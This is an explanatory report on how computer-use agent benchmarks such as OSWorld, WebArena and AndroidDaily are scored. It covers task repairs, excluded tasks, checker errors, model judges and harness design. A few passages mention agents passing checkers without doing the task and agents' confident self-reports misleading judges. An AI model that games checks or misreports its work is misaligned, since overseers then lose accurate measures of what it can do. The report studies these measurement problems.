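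Testers also have to decide what to do with runs that crash. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) analyzes runs of Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on the command line. About 27% of the original runs ended in infrastructure errors, such as sandbox crashes and setup timeouts, and the analysis excludes them. An agent that completed 50 of 100 runs, with 27 others crashing, would have a success rate of 50% if testers counted the crashes as failures and 68.5% (50 of 73) if they excluded them.

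Dropping crashed runs is fair if the crashes have nothing to do with the agent. But an agent that opens dozens of programs may crash its own machine, and dropping those runs would hide a weakness. Rerunning only the crashed tasks has the same drawback, so a report should give the number of crashes as well as the score.

### The repair of July 2025

Xie and colleagues spent more than 400 hours on four rounds of checks before releasing OSWorld in April 2024. Over the next 15 months, AI companies and other users still reported about 300 problems. XLANG Lab fixed them with a team of roughly ten people over about two months and released the result as OSWorld-Verified on 28 July 2025.

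Many of the problems came from websites that had changed since 2024. One task required the agent to export results from speedtest.net as a CSV file, but the site had removed that function. The car rental site Budget.com had added a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors. Some booking tasks no longer had valid dates.

Other tasks had been ambiguous from the start. "Fill all blank cells" could refer to the whole sheet or only the table. A request to switch off Bluetooth caused problems for agents when the machine had no working Bluetooth, because they could reasonably report either success or that the task was impossible. Another task was to join two CSV files, but the instruction didn't specify what to do with the second header row.

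XLANG Lab preferred to change the checker rather than the task, to keep scores as continuous as possible. For the CSV task, the checker now accepts any valid way of joining the files. The agent still receives the same instruction and files, so the task is no easier or harder. Rewriting the instruction might change the agent's behavior as well as the checker's verdict, and nobody could then tell which had changed the score.

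Changing the checker doesn't help when a task has become impossible, so the team changed some of the tasks themselves. It replaced the ticket site SeatGeek with Ticketek and extended booking periods from four months to more than eight. It also rewrote some instructions, for example to require that the agent use only GIMP's built-in features.

XLANG Lab says it changed task descriptions only when absolutely necessary, but Epoch AI found that the update affected most of the instructions. Some of those edits may have been small, but scores from before July 2025 still come from a noticeably different test. The lab advises users to compare new results only with other new results.

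### Epoch AI's review and the appearance of progress

Epoch AI reviewed OSWorld some time after this repair. One of the review's two authors inspected and categorized all 361 tasks that don't need Google Drive, and the other gave a second opinion on a random sample. Most of the published percentages reflect the rate at which the two agreed. They found that:

- about 10% of tasks depend on live data from the internet
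- about 10% have serious errors that make them invalid
- about 10% of the instructions had changed again since July 2025.

These groups can overlap, so they don't add up to 30% of the benchmark. The figure for errors also depends partly on judgment. In one task, the agent has to "align" the first text box on a slide, which could mean moving the box or the text inside it. One author considered the task hopelessly ambiguous, while the other thought the intended meaning was the best guess.

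The tasks with live data can break at any time. In one, the agent looks for the cheapest New York hotel on TripAdvisor for the following weekend. The checker finds information by its exact position in the page's code, so if TripAdvisor reorganizes the page, every agent will fail the task until somebody updates the checker.

Repairing such tasks can make agents appear to have improved. Suppose that 36 of the 361 tasks are broken so that no agent can complete them, and that an agent completes 80% of the other 325. It has 260 successes and scores 72.0%. If the maintainers then repair the broken tasks and the same agent completes 29 of them, its score rises to 80.1%.

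The increase depends on the agent. One that completes 20% of the working tasks would gain only two points from the same repair, because it would fail most of the repaired tasks. Repairs can therefore widen the gap between strong and weak agents. They can also lower scores if the old checker accepted wrong results.

In XLANG Lab's July 2025 tests on OSWorld, the best agent scored 60.8%. By the time Epoch AI reviewed the benchmark, the best score was almost 70%, but about 10% of the instructions had changed in the meantime. If every changed task had gone from impossible to solved, the edits alone could explain the whole increase. That is very unlikely, but only rerunning the older agents on the newer tasks could show how much of the increase was real. The rise from 12% in 2024 to at least 86% in 2026 is far too large for edits on this scale to explain.

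### Which tasks are in the total

The list of tasks can change a score even when every task works. Suppose that an agent completes 300 OSWorld tasks. If the tester counts all 369, the success rate is:

300 / 369 = 81.3%

If the tester leaves out the eight Google Drive tasks, and none of the 300 successes was among them, it is:

300 / 361 = 83.1%

The 1.8-point difference is as large as many of the improvements that developers announce. The Drive tasks often fail to start, so the longer list may include eight failures that no agent could have avoided. An agent that could complete the Drive tasks as often as other tasks would score about the same with either list. OSWorld testers are asked to state which task total they used.

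Exclusions are a bigger problem when each developer chooses its own. WebVoyager is a set of 643 tasks on 15 live websites, and its creators haven't actively maintained it. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) reports that the developers of the agent Browser Use excluded 55 tasks as "impossible", although many were only difficult. The developers of Skyvern, another agent, rewrote many tasks in ways that made them easier. An agent that completed 500 tasks would score 77.8% on the full list and 85.0% if the 55 tasks were excluded.

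*Emergence WebVoyager* recommends officially removing impossible tasks and recalculating all earlier scores without them. Recalculating works well if testers have published a result for each task. It doesn't help when a task has been rewritten, because the old result is for a different task.

Fixed versions are a more practical solution. Shen and colleagues release OS-Omni in numbered sets of 300 tasks and report each result with its version number. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) introduces a benchmark of web research tasks whose maintainers record each repair as a new version and archive the old one. OSWorld-Verified, by contrast, replaced the original tasks in place, and Epoch AI notes that people often still call it just "OSWorld". A reader who sees only that name and a percentage can't tell which tasks the agent attempted.

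### Live services, virtual machines and simulated apps

*An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) found that 47% of the older web tasks it examined were invalid or had outdated reference solutions. The paper's replacement benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, still uses live sites and needs continuing maintenance. Benchmark designers can avoid much of this maintenance by not using live websites, but they lose some realism. *AndroidDaily* (Sui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in commercial apps on real phones, while *AppSim-Bench* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses imitations of popular apps.

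| Environment | Example | What is realistic | What can still vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live websites | Online-Mind2Web: 300 tasks on 136 sites | Real sites and current content | Layout, content and blocks on automated visitors |
| Commercial apps on real phones | AndroidDaily: 350 tasks in 94 apps | Popular apps, with their delays and pop-ups | Recommendations, advertisements and experiments by the app's owner |
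| Real programs in a virtual machine | OSWorld: 369 tasks | Real desktop software, mostly open-source | Machine speed and any live data |
| Simulated apps | AppSim-Bench: 557 tasks in 17 apps | The screens and menus that the tasks need | Very little, apart from device speed |

On live services, the safest comparison is between agents that ran at about the same time. *RMSWeb* (2026) tested all its web agents within one period for this reason. Sui and colleagues also fix the app versions, standardize the accounts and prepare each phone before a session. A person watches the run and steps in only for problems such as the screen switching off. Sui and colleagues still describe their absolute scores as a snapshot, because a company can change an app's content without releasing a new version.

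Virtual machines give testers much more control, but the benchmarks that use them have tended to run Linux. Xie and colleagues chose Linux for OSWorld partly because Windows and macOS have licensing restrictions. Results from OS-Omni suggest that this choice inflates agents' scores. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 85.4% of the OS-Omni tasks on Linux, 62.5% on Windows, 54.2% on macOS and 41.7% on the iPhone. People scored between 74.6% and 79.8% on all four. Each platform has its own 48 tasks and its own software for executing actions, so the operating system may not explain the whole gap. But the human scores make it unlikely that the Linux tasks were much easier. A high score on a Linux benchmark is therefore weak evidence that an agent can operate an iPhone or a Mac.

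Simulated apps offer the most control. Before each AppSim-Bench task, the software clears the app and restores the same messages, products or bookings. To test how realistic the apps look, Feng and colleagues showed seven people matching screens from real and simulated apps and asked which was real. The participants were undecided in 46.3% of 510 judgments. When they chose, they mistook the simulation for the real app 19.0% of the time. With sequences of screens, the share of mistakes fell to 15.2%. Feng and colleagues take these results as evidence of high visual fidelity, although participants who chose were usually right.

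How the apps behave matters more than how they look. AppSim-Bench leaves out advertisements, personalized recommendations, network delays and loading failures. Feng and colleagues argue that these are largely separate from an agent's ability to achieve the required result. The AndroidDaily tests give good reason to doubt this. In one run, the agent chose a cinema from a list, but before its tap reached the phone, the app inserted an AI-generated answer that pushed the list down, so the tap opened the wrong item. Sui and colleagues also found that the strongest models recovered from slow pages and pop-ups much better than models with special GUI training, and attribute much of the difference in scores to this.

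Testing in a simulated app that waits for each tap probably inflates the scores of slow models and agents that recover badly. Simulated apps can still be useful for comparing models. Gemini 3 Pro scored above ByteDance's Seed 1.8 on both benchmarks, by 58.6% to 46.3% in the real apps and by 49.9% to 32.1% in the simulated ones. The simulated tasks weren't easier overall, since both models scored lower on them.

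Designers can also restore some of the missing disruption in a repeatable form, as *OSWorld 2.0* does with emails and chat messages that arrive during its tasks. This requires extra checks, because an agent may fail because the planned change never happened or came too early. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) runs such checks before testing any agent. It confirms that the change occurs once and at the right moment, that a scripted solution can still complete the task, and that the checker accepts correct results and rejects wrong ones.

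In a set of clinic booking tasks, the location of an appointment changes after the agent has seen it. Claude Opus 5 completed none of 16 tasks when the confirmation page showed nothing extra, 2 of 16 when the page included a reminder to check the original record, and 15 of 16 when it displayed the new location. The appointment changed in the same way in all three conditions, so the difference in scores came from a single line on the confirmation page.

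## How a finished task is judged a success or a failure

A program could judge the 6:30 alarm task by checking the clock app's database for an active alarm at that time, or by searching the agent's closing message for "6:30". A language model or a person could instead judge it from the screenshots. These methods can produce different verdicts on the same run, and a wrong verdict changes the score even though the agent's behavior was the same.

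### Four kinds of checker

The most direct method is to inspect the files or data that the agent was supposed to change. OSWorld and AndroidWorld mostly work this way. WorkArena, a set of office tasks on the business platform ServiceNow, does too, using programs that read the relevant records and fields.

Checking the app's database avoids relying on the agent's own account, which may say that a booking was canceled when it wasn't. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai et al., 2026), which describes a system that writes checkers for other kinds of agent tasks, argues for this independence from the agent's account. But the benchmark needs access to the app's data, which commercial apps rarely give.

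Many web tasks end with an answer or a page, so their checkers match text or web addresses. ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified*, the guide to a repaired version of the web benchmark WebArena, gives an example of each. In one, the agent has to find the number of successful orders in each month from January to May 2023. The checker converts the month names to a standard form, so that "Jan" and "January" match, and compares the five counts with the stored answer. In the other, the agent has to open the user's to-do page, and the checker looks for a visit to "/dashboard/todos".

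Model judges can work without access to an app's data. Sui and colleagues built one called GRADE for AndroidDaily, their benchmark of commercial phone apps. Each task has a written guideline that covers what the agent must do, how good its output must be and what it must avoid. A model goes through the screenshots in order and collects evidence, such as a price that appears on only one screen. A second stage compares this evidence with the guideline and passes or fails the run.

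Human reviewers can recognize a good solution that nobody anticipated, but they are slow. Labeling 1,019 runs for *OSReward*, a test of model judges, took about 800 hours of work (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). People also miss details. On 100 visually ambiguous AndroidDaily runs, five non-experts each agreed with the expert verdicts only 49% to 60% of the time, or 56% to 67% when they had written guidelines.

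### Final results, whole runs and partial credit

Checking the final state lets the agent take any route, unlike matching its actions against a recording. But the final state may not contain all the evidence. Sui and colleagues give the example of an agent that completes a payment that the user asked only to preview. A check for the right order would pass that run, but a check of the whole run should catch the unrequested payment.

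Checking the final state can also fail an agent for doing too much. *AgentOccam* (2024) describes WebArena tasks that ask the agent to draft a message to a shop owner through a contact form. All the capable models tested in the paper sent the message unless told otherwise. Sending it empties the form, so the checker finds a blank field and marks the task as failed. That verdict is debatable, because the instruction doesn't specify whether to send the draft, and somebody who asks for a draft may want to read it first.

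Most benchmarks grade a task only as pass or fail, while a partial score like OSWorld 2.0's also shows how far a failed run got. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) measured partial progress after every step, so the score can fall again if the agent overwrites a correct entry or leaves the right page. They examined 40 failed GPT-5.5 runs that had used up their 25 steps, all of which score zero under pass-or-fail grading. At their best point, the runs had reached 56.2% of their subgoals on average, and eight had reached at least 80%.

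Agents that only make a good start can earn a lot of partial credit. In GPT-5.5's progress notes, the first two actions accounted for about 43 percentage points of progress on average. An agent that opens the right report has made progress, but a user who needed the figures in it still doesn't have them.

### An audit of 150 failures

A checker can mark a completed task as failed (a false negative) or an uncompleted task as passed (a false positive). In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), Dong, Ma and colleagues looked for false negatives in 150 publicly released runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures.

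Dong and colleagues first had GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model judge every run independently, using the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the runs without seeing the models' verdicts. The 104 included all 74 runs on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure. Where the two human groups agreed, their verdict was final, and a majority vote settled any disagreement. For the other 46 runs, the final verdict was the one the two models shared.

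They concluded that 23 of the 150 failure verdicts were wrong (15.3%, with a 95% interval of 10.4% to 22.0%). Of these, 16 were false negatives and seven came from broken tasks that the agent had no fair chance to complete. In another five cases, there was too little evidence to decide.

| Benchmark | What its checker inspects | Failures reviewed | False negatives | Broken tasks | Wrong verdicts |
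|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Final state of the machine and applications | 57 | 8 | 2 | 10 (17.5%) |
| WebArena | Answers, addresses and page content | 23 | 5 | 0 | 5 (21.7%) |
| VisualWebArena | The same, plus images | 23 | 3 | 0 | 3 (13.0%) |
| WorkArena | ServiceNow records and fields | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 (0%) |
| AssistantBench | Answers found on the open web | 23 | 0 | 5 | 5 (21.7%) |
| All | | 150 | 16 | 7 | 23 (15.3%) |

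In one WebArena run, the agent correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book, but the checker rejected the answer. One OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery. Most of OSWorld's errors occurred because the checkers didn't recognize valid solutions. XLANG Lab had found similar cases before it repaired OSWorld in 2025. For example, the designers had marked a task to change the background in the code editor VS Code as impossible, but agents could do it by installing an extension.

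WorkArena's result suggests that checking exact records works well, at least for tasks with one correct set of entries. OSWorld also inspects stored data but still had eight false negatives, so direct inspection isn't enough if the designers overlooked some valid results. The samples are also small. The same interval method gives roughly 10% to 29% for OSWorld and 0% to 14% for WorkArena, so the real difference may be much smaller than it looks.

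The overall rate of wrong verdicts also depends on who reviews the runs. On the 104 runs that every reviewer checked, the Claude model judged 7.7% of the verdicts wrong, while one of the human groups judged 20.2% wrong. The web runs also came from older agents, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The audit is good evidence that runs are wrongly marked as failures often enough to matter, but its rates are too uncertain to correct a particular agent's score.

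Dong and colleagues sampled no successes, so their study can't estimate false positives and therefore can't show whether scores are too low overall. An earlier study, *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025), measured both false positives and false negatives by comparing the official checkers' verdicts with expert labels on 1,302 runs from web benchmarks. About 16% of the runs that the checkers passed were really failures, and the checkers missed about 44% of the real successes. Missed successes far outnumbered false passes, so the official success rate was only about two-thirds of the experts' rate.

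False positives still matter, especially for agents trained to maximize a score. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026) cites audits which found that agents could pass some checkers without doing the task.

### What wrong verdicts do to a score

The audit's percentages are shares of failures, so nobody should add them directly to a success rate. If an agent fails 30% of its runs and 14% of those failures are false negatives, as in the OSWorld sample, the effect on its score is:

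30% × 14% = 4.2 percentage points

The recorded score is 70%, but the correct score is 74.2% if there are no false positives. In that case, the checker rejected 4.2 of every 74.2 valid solutions, or 5.7%. This rate is more useful for comparing agents than the 14%, which is the share of recorded failures that were valid solutions.

As agents become more capable, false negatives (valid solutions marked as failures) make up a larger share of their recorded failures, even if the checker stays the same. If a checker rejects 5% of valid solutions, only about 1% of the recorded failures are wrong for an agent that really completes 20% of tasks. For an agent that completes 90%, the figure is 31%, because it has few real failures.

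Both kinds of error fit into one formula. Let p be the share of tasks that the agent really completes, a the share of valid solutions that the checker rejects, and b the share of failed attempts that it accepts:

recorded success rate = p × (1 − a) + (1 − p) × b

If a checker has the same false-positive rate a and false-negative rate b for two agents, the gap between their scores shrinks to (1 − a − b) times the real gap. When a + b is less than 1, the better agent still scores higher, and the order can reverse only if the checker's error rates differ between the agents.

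Here is a constructed example with no false positives. The first agent really completes 70% of tasks and the second 66%, but the checker rejects 14% of the first agent's valid solutions and 5% of the second's:

first agent: 70% × 0.86 = 60.2%

second agent: 66% × 0.95 = 62.7%

The weaker agent now leads by 2.5 points. This could happen if the stronger agent often uses methods that the designers didn't expect or phrases its answers unusually.

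Gan and colleagues' review includes real cases of unequal errors. They ran GPT-5.5 on WebArena-Lite, a selection of 165 WebArena tasks, in four set-ups, with budgets of 15 or 25 steps and with or without a written guide to the procedure. People then reviewed every run that the official checker had marked as a failure.

| Set-up | Official successes | After human review | Points recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
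| 15 steps, no guide | 49 | 58 | 5.45 |
| 15 steps, guide | 49 | 61 | 7.27 |
| 25 steps, no guide | 43 | 57 | 8.49 |
| 25 steps, guide | 51 | 63 | 7.27 |

At 15 steps, the set-ups with and without the guide were tied before the review, but afterwards the one with the guide led by three tasks. Without the guide, the shorter budget's lead fell from six tasks to one. None of the four set-ups overtook another. Each set-up ran each task only once, with the same model. The reviewers didn't check the successes, so the corrected scores may still contain false positives. But the review shows that checker errors can create or hide differences of several tasks, even when the underlying model is the same.

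### Repairs to WebArena

Text matching in WebArena can produce both kinds of error. *Surfer 2* (2025), which presents a computer-use agent, counts 176 tasks that use the "must include" rule, which searches the agent's answer for required text, and only 45 that require an exact match. A "must include" check can pass an answer that contains the right text along with something wrong, while an exact match can reject a correct answer for its punctuation. Before testing the agent, its developers also corrected errors in the stored labels of 71 tasks.

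*WebArena Verified*, released in 2025, is a shared, repaired version of WebArena that researchers can use instead of making their own private corrections. Its developers reviewed all 812 tasks, clarified ambiguous instructions and corrected checks that didn't match the tasks. When a task requires the agent to change something, the new checks verify the stored data.

The agent also has to return its answer in a fixed format, with separate fields for the type of task, the outcome and any data it found. The checker compares the values by type instead of using the text search, so different ways of writing the same date or price count as equal. The changes reduced false negatives by about 11% on the one baseline agent tested.

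The repairs also remove some false positives. When a task required data from a page, the original checker might pass an agent that reached the page but never reported the data. The new checker verifies both the page visit and the task type the agent reported. This creates a small risk that an agent that does the work will fail for reporting the wrong task type, though ServiceNow argues that modern models rarely have trouble with the format.

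The new version records the traffic between the browser and the website, so researchers can recheck a saved run without restarting the site. Each result also includes the software version and a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the tasks or the checker.

Scores reported under the same benchmark name can come from different sets of tasks. *WebArena Verified* describes a "Hard" subset of 137 tasks, but the version in ServiceNow's guide has 258. *Web$hell* (2026) reports results on 789 of the 812 tasks in the full set, because the other 23 needed a copy of Wikipedia that the team couldn't download.

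### How reliable model judges are

GRADE's verdicts matched the human labels on 87.37% of 879 AndroidDaily runs. Human labelers had failed about 76% of those runs, so marking every run a failure would have matched their labels about 76% of the time. GRADE made 86 false positives and 25 false negatives, so it passed 274 runs, compared with the 213 that people passed.

Sui and colleagues also tried the same procedure with other models as the judge. Their counts show what success rate each judge would have reported for the same runs:

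| Judge | Agreement with human labels | Runs passed | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | – | 213 | 24.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.4% | 274 | 31.2% |
| Seed 1.8 | 83.7% | 280 | 31.9% |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 84.2% | 316 | 35.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.5% | 344 | 39.1% |
| GPT-4o | 65.6% | 469 | 53.4% |

Switching the judge from Gemini 3 Pro to GPT-4o would raise the reported success rate by 22 points. GPT-4o is an old model, but even the best judge in the table overstates the rate by seven points. Sui and colleagues found that most false positives happened because the judge missed a small visible error, such as the agent selecting the wrong item. They pooled the error counts for all the agents, so it isn't clear whether GRADE is equally accurate for each one. This matters because the judge was a Gemini model, as were the two highest-scoring agents.

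Sun and colleagues tested 27 models as judges on their own set of human-labeled agent runs from websites, phones, Windows and Linux. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was right on 89.7% of the runs. Its accuracy fell to 69.7% on a harder subset, mostly runs on which the human annotators had disagreed. About 70% of the runs in that subset were failures, so a judge that marked every run as a failure would have done about as well.

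Judges were usually too lenient. False positives outnumbered false negatives three to one across all judges, and about two to one for the strongest. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model judge in OSWorld 2.0, accepted 97.5% of the successful runs but also 19.7% of the failed ones. If it judged whole runs at those rates, an agent that completed 20% of its tasks would score about 35%, and one that completed 80% would score about 82%. Leniency therefore raises weak agents' scores most and makes the gap between agents look smaller. The effect on OSWorld 2.0 should be much smaller, because programs make most of its checks.

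Judges are probably lenient mainly because they rely on the agent's own account. When Sun and colleagues removed the text of the agent's thoughts and actions, 22.7% of verdicts changed, compared with only 5% to 7% when they changed which screenshots the judge saw. An agent that confidently reports success can therefore mislead the judge even if the last screen shows that something is missing. Checking programs written by a model tend to err in the other direction. Zhang and colleagues found that such programs mostly rejected correct work.

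Running a judge again or combining several judges doesn't solve the problem. A judge changed 6% to 9% of its verdicts when it reassessed the same runs with some randomness in its answers. A majority vote of the three best judges was only about one point more accurate than the best judge alone, because they tended to make the same mistakes.

Model judges are still useful where no program can inspect the result, as in most commercial apps. A benchmark that uses one should keep the judge model and its instructions fixed. It should also report, on a sample labeled by people, how often the judge passes failed tasks and how often it fails successful ones. The rate of agreement with human labels alone can hide a large bias toward one verdict, as GRADE's results show.

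### Checking once or after every step

When success is checked also matters. In *Succeed or Learn Slowly*, Papoudakis, Coste and colleagues (2025) checked after every step instead of only at the end, and stopped the run at the first success. The phone agent they trained completed 51.3% of the 80 AndroidWorld tasks they tested it on, out of 116 in the benchmark.

Let cₜ be 1 if the phone meets the task's requirements after step t, and 0 otherwise. For a run of T steps, the two rules are:

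check after every step: success = the largest of c₁, c₂, …, c_T

check at the end: success = c_T

For the same run, a rule that checks whether the agent reached the goal state at any point can never give a lower score than a rule that checks only the final state. For example, an agent might set a 6:30 alarm correctly and then tap the switch next to it, turning the alarm off. The run passes under the first rule and fails under the second.

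Checking after every step also means the agent doesn't need to recognize when it has finished. The action list in Papoudakis and colleagues' study has no "finished" action, so their agent could neither stop too early nor carry on after a success. On a real phone, the agent has to recognize success itself because nobody tells it.

This rule also affected the choice of tasks. In verification tasks, the required setting may already be correct, and the agent only has to confirm this and leave it alone. Checking at every step made these tasks trivial, so Papoudakis and colleagues left them out. They also excluded questions that need an answer and tasks that need free-form actions, such as drawing. Most of the excluded tasks were easy, so the remaining 80 are harder on average. The task selection probably lowered the score while the frequent checks raised it, so the 51.3% can't be converted into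 a score on the full benchmark.

The advantage of frequent checks probably varies a lot between agents. Gan and colleagues classified 102 failed GPT-5.5 runs by their main cause. At most one failed mainly because the agent didn't stop properly after completing the task, but 13 failed because it answered too early. None of the 40 runs they examined that had reached the step limit had met all the requirements at any point, so checking after every step would still have counted them as failures.

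Smaller models may benefit more, since several of those tested on MobiBench lost most of their whole-task score on the opening and finishing steps. Papoudakis and colleagues' agent is also small, with eight billion parameters. A fair test would give the agent a "finished" action, train it to use the action and score the same runs under both rules.

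## What the agent sees, what it can do and the software around the model

At every step of a task, the harness, which is the software around the model, controls how the screen is presented, what is repeated about earlier steps and which actions are allowed. Im and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on MobiBench and changed only the harness. The share of completed tasks ranged from 4.72% to 42.72%.

### One decision, from screen to tap

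Suppose an agent has reached the list of alarms and now has to tap the plus sign. In the agent that Im and colleagues adapted from M3A for these tests, the decision goes through up to six stages:

1. Screen. The harness takes a screenshot, reads the accessibility tree, or does both. In the tree, the plus sign might be element 14, a clickable button with the description "Add alarm".
2. Instructions. The harness writes a prompt with the user's request, the allowed actions and rules for using them, such as when to scroll.
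3. Memory. It adds a record of the earlier steps.
4. Model call. The model returns one action, such as a click on element 14.
5. Self-review, which is optional. A second call asks whether the action brings the task closer to completion. If the answer is no, the model receives the criticism and tries again.
6. Execution. On a live phone, the harness converts element 14 into a position and taps there.

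A raw screenshot shows everything a person would see, but the model has to work out where its target is. With an accessibility tree, the model can name an element instead of pointing at it. Full trees are very long, so Im and colleagues tested two shorter forms: an HTML-like text that keeps the layout and a flat list of the elements an agent can use. Some software, including many iPhone apps, doesn't give the agent access to a tree.

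Numbered marks combine the screenshot and the tree. The harness takes the elements' positions from the tree and draws a numbered box around each element on the screenshot. The model sees the plus sign with "14" next to it and answers with that number. A button that is missing from the tree gets no number, even if it is clearly visible on the screenshot. Without a tree, software can detect buttons and read text from the image, but it makes more mistakes.

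Harnesses also limit how much the model sees of earlier steps, because screenshots take up a lot of the prompt. *MyPCBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026), a set of 184 personal-assistant tasks on a simulated desktop, kept the full text record of actions but only the 20 latest screenshots. Other harnesses keep far fewer. In tests on *CUA-Lite* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a platform for running many models on existing benchmarks, the small model Qwen3.5-4B completed 14.6% of 256 phone tasks with one screenshot in memory and 17.6% with up to four. The second figure comes from a single run, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

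### MobiBench's module experiment

Im and colleagues began with a simple option for each module: a text-only tree for the screen, a list of raw actions as memory, a prompt that asks only for the next action, and no self-review. They tried every way of presenting the screen, kept the best one, then did the same for memory and the remaining modules. This table shows whole-task success, and each group of rows keeps the best choices from the groups above it.

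| Module | Option | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | Text tree, HTML-like (starting point) | 27.17% | 5.91% |
| | Flat text list | 28.15% | 4.53% |
| | Raw screenshot | 4.72% | 2.56% |
| | Screenshot with detected elements and text | 16.14% | 5.51% |
| | Numbered marks and text tree | 32.68% | 10.63% |
| | Raw screenshot and text tree | 31.50% | 15.94% |
| Memory | Raw actions | 32.68% | 15.94% |
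| | Summary written before each action | 41.93% | 19.69% |
| | Summary written after each action | 42.72% | 24.61% |
| Prompting style | Action only | 42.72% | 24.61% |
| | Reasoning before each action | 40.94% | 32.68% |
| | Worked examples | 42.32% | 25.59% |
| Self-review | Off | 42.72% | 32.68% |
| | On | 38.19% | 26.77% |

GPT-4.1 completes between 24 and 217 of the 508 tasks depending on its configuration, a difference of 38 percentage points. About 28 of those points come from replacing the raw screenshot with numbered marks and a text tree, and the other ten come from better memory. The other two modules added nothing. The gain from tuning is 15.6 points when measured from the starting configuration instead of the worst one.

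In MobiBench, GPT-4.1 got 39.39% of steps right with raw screenshots and 73.64% with the HTML-like text, probably because it was poor at giving exact positions. Newer models have largely overcome this weakness. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, where the model gets a new screenshot after each tap or swipe, GPT-6 Astra completed 84.5% of AndroidWorld. MobiBench's result is good evidence that how a harness presents the screen can dominate a score, but it doesn't show that the best models of late 2026 still need a text tree.

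Summaries help because a raw record such as "click element 14" means little once the screen has changed, while a summary can record that the agent opened the form for a new alarm. The harness can request the summary along with the action, or wait and have the model compare the screens before and after the action. Waiting raised the number of completed tasks by only four for GPT-4.1 but by 25 for GPT-4.1 mini. On a live phone, comparing the screens could also reveal that a tap had no effect. MobiBench can't measure that benefit, because it rewrites the agent's history to follow the recorded route.

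The best prompting style depended on the model. When prompted to write out their reasoning before each action, GPT-4.1 mini completed 41 more tasks and GPT-4.1 completed nine fewer. Qwen3-VL-8B did best with worked examples. All the percentages in the table correspond to whole numbers of tasks, so they probably come from single runs. The nine-task difference could therefore be chance, though the 41-task difference is much harder to explain that way. The smallest model, GPT-4.1 nano, never scored above 3.74% with any combination.

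Self-review lowered GPT-4.1's success rate by 4.5 points. Only about 53% of the actions the reviewer flagged were wrong. The agent corrected 80 wrong actions but replaced 127 correct ones with wrong ones, a net loss of 47 steps out of 4,173. Because one wrong step fails a whole MobiBench task, the agent completed 23 fewer tasks.

The review prompt made false alarms likely because it told the model to be "extremely strict" and to reject an action that looked "even slightly misaligned" with the goal. The experiment is therefore evidence against this particular reviewer, and a more lenient one might do better.

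### What tuning one module at a time leaves out

The options in the table allow 108 combinations for each model (6 × 3 × 3 × 2), and the experiment reports 11 of them. Testing so few saves a lot of time and money, but it assumes that a module's best option stays the best when the others change. With GPT-4.1, numbered marks beat the plain screenshot and tree by only six tasks, before the agent had summaries. The plain screenshot and tree might have won with summaries, but Im and colleagues didn't report that combination.

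Modules interact when the effect of one depends on another. Let S be the success rate with a given screen format (A or B), with self-review on or off:

interaction = [S(A, on) − S(A, off)] − [S(B, on) − S(B, off)]

Im and colleagues repeated the tuning without accessibility trees, as a test of apps that don't provide them. GPT-4.1's best result was 26.97%, with a screenshot and automatic captions for its elements. Self-review lowered that to 26.77%, a loss of one task. If A is the format with numbered marks and a tree, and B is the one with captions, the interaction is:

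(38.19 − 42.72) − (26.77 − 26.97) = −4.33 points

Self-review was therefore much more harmful with the tree than without it. Reasoning before each action also had a larger effect with the tree, raising GPT-4.1 mini's score by 8.1 points, compared with 3.3 without it. These comparisons are rough because the scores start from different levels and probably come from single runs. But they suggest that adding up the gains from separate modules doesn't predict the score of a new combination.

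The order of tuning also affects how much each module appears to contribute. If Im and colleagues had improved the memory first, the screen format might have appeared to contribute less. Because they chose the best options using the same tasks on which they reported results, the scores for those options are probably slightly too high.

A harness tuned for one model can also make another look worse than it is. Im and colleagues ran the newer GPT-5.1 in the configuration that had worked best for GPT-4.1. GPT-5.1 completed 40.55% of tasks without extended reasoning, about two percentage points less than GPT-4.1, and 44.29% at its highest reasoning effort. It may have needed different software to perform at its best.

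### Checking with tools

A harness can check an agent's work without having the model review it. In *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026), Huawei's openJiuwen team built a desktop harness that does this with ordinary software. After each click or keystroke, the harness reports whether the action succeeded and returns a new picture of the window. The agent can also check a saved file by reading it from disk instead of relying on the screen.

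The harness keeps only the latest three screenshots but repeats a short briefing about the task at the end of every prompt. It also tracks facts that no screenshot shows: how many GUI actions the agent has used, which windows have unsaved edits, and whether the same call keeps failing. It first warns the agent about a repeated failure and then refuses the call. Before the task begins, a separate read-only pass checks whether the necessary files and programs exist, and it can end the task if it finds evidence that the task is impossible.

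With this harness, one unmodified model scored 93.5% on OSWorld-Verified, compared with 83.4% for Anthropic's own agent using the same model. The openJiuwen team also reports that removing any one of the harness's main mechanisms lowered accuracy or raised cost.

Some of the improvement may be specific to OSWorld. The prompt includes about two dozen working rules, most of which the team wrote after seeing the agent fail. The feasibility check also suits this benchmark unusually well, because 29 of its 369 tasks are deliberately impossible. The check would probably help less with ordinary office work.

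### Clicking, commands and code

An agent can earn much of its score on a GUI benchmark with commands and code, as GPT-5.5 did on OSWorld 2.0. Writing commands and code requires different skills from clicking. Epoch AI estimates that about 15% of OSWorld tasks need only a terminal, the text window where people type commands. In another 30%, terminal commands and Python scripts can replace much of the intended GUI use.

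In one OSWorld task, the agent is told to close a frozen program from the command line. In another, it has to install an extension in VS Code, which takes a single command or several clicks. In a third, it has to fill each blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value above it. The agent first has to find out which spreadsheet is open, but a short script can then fill the cells.

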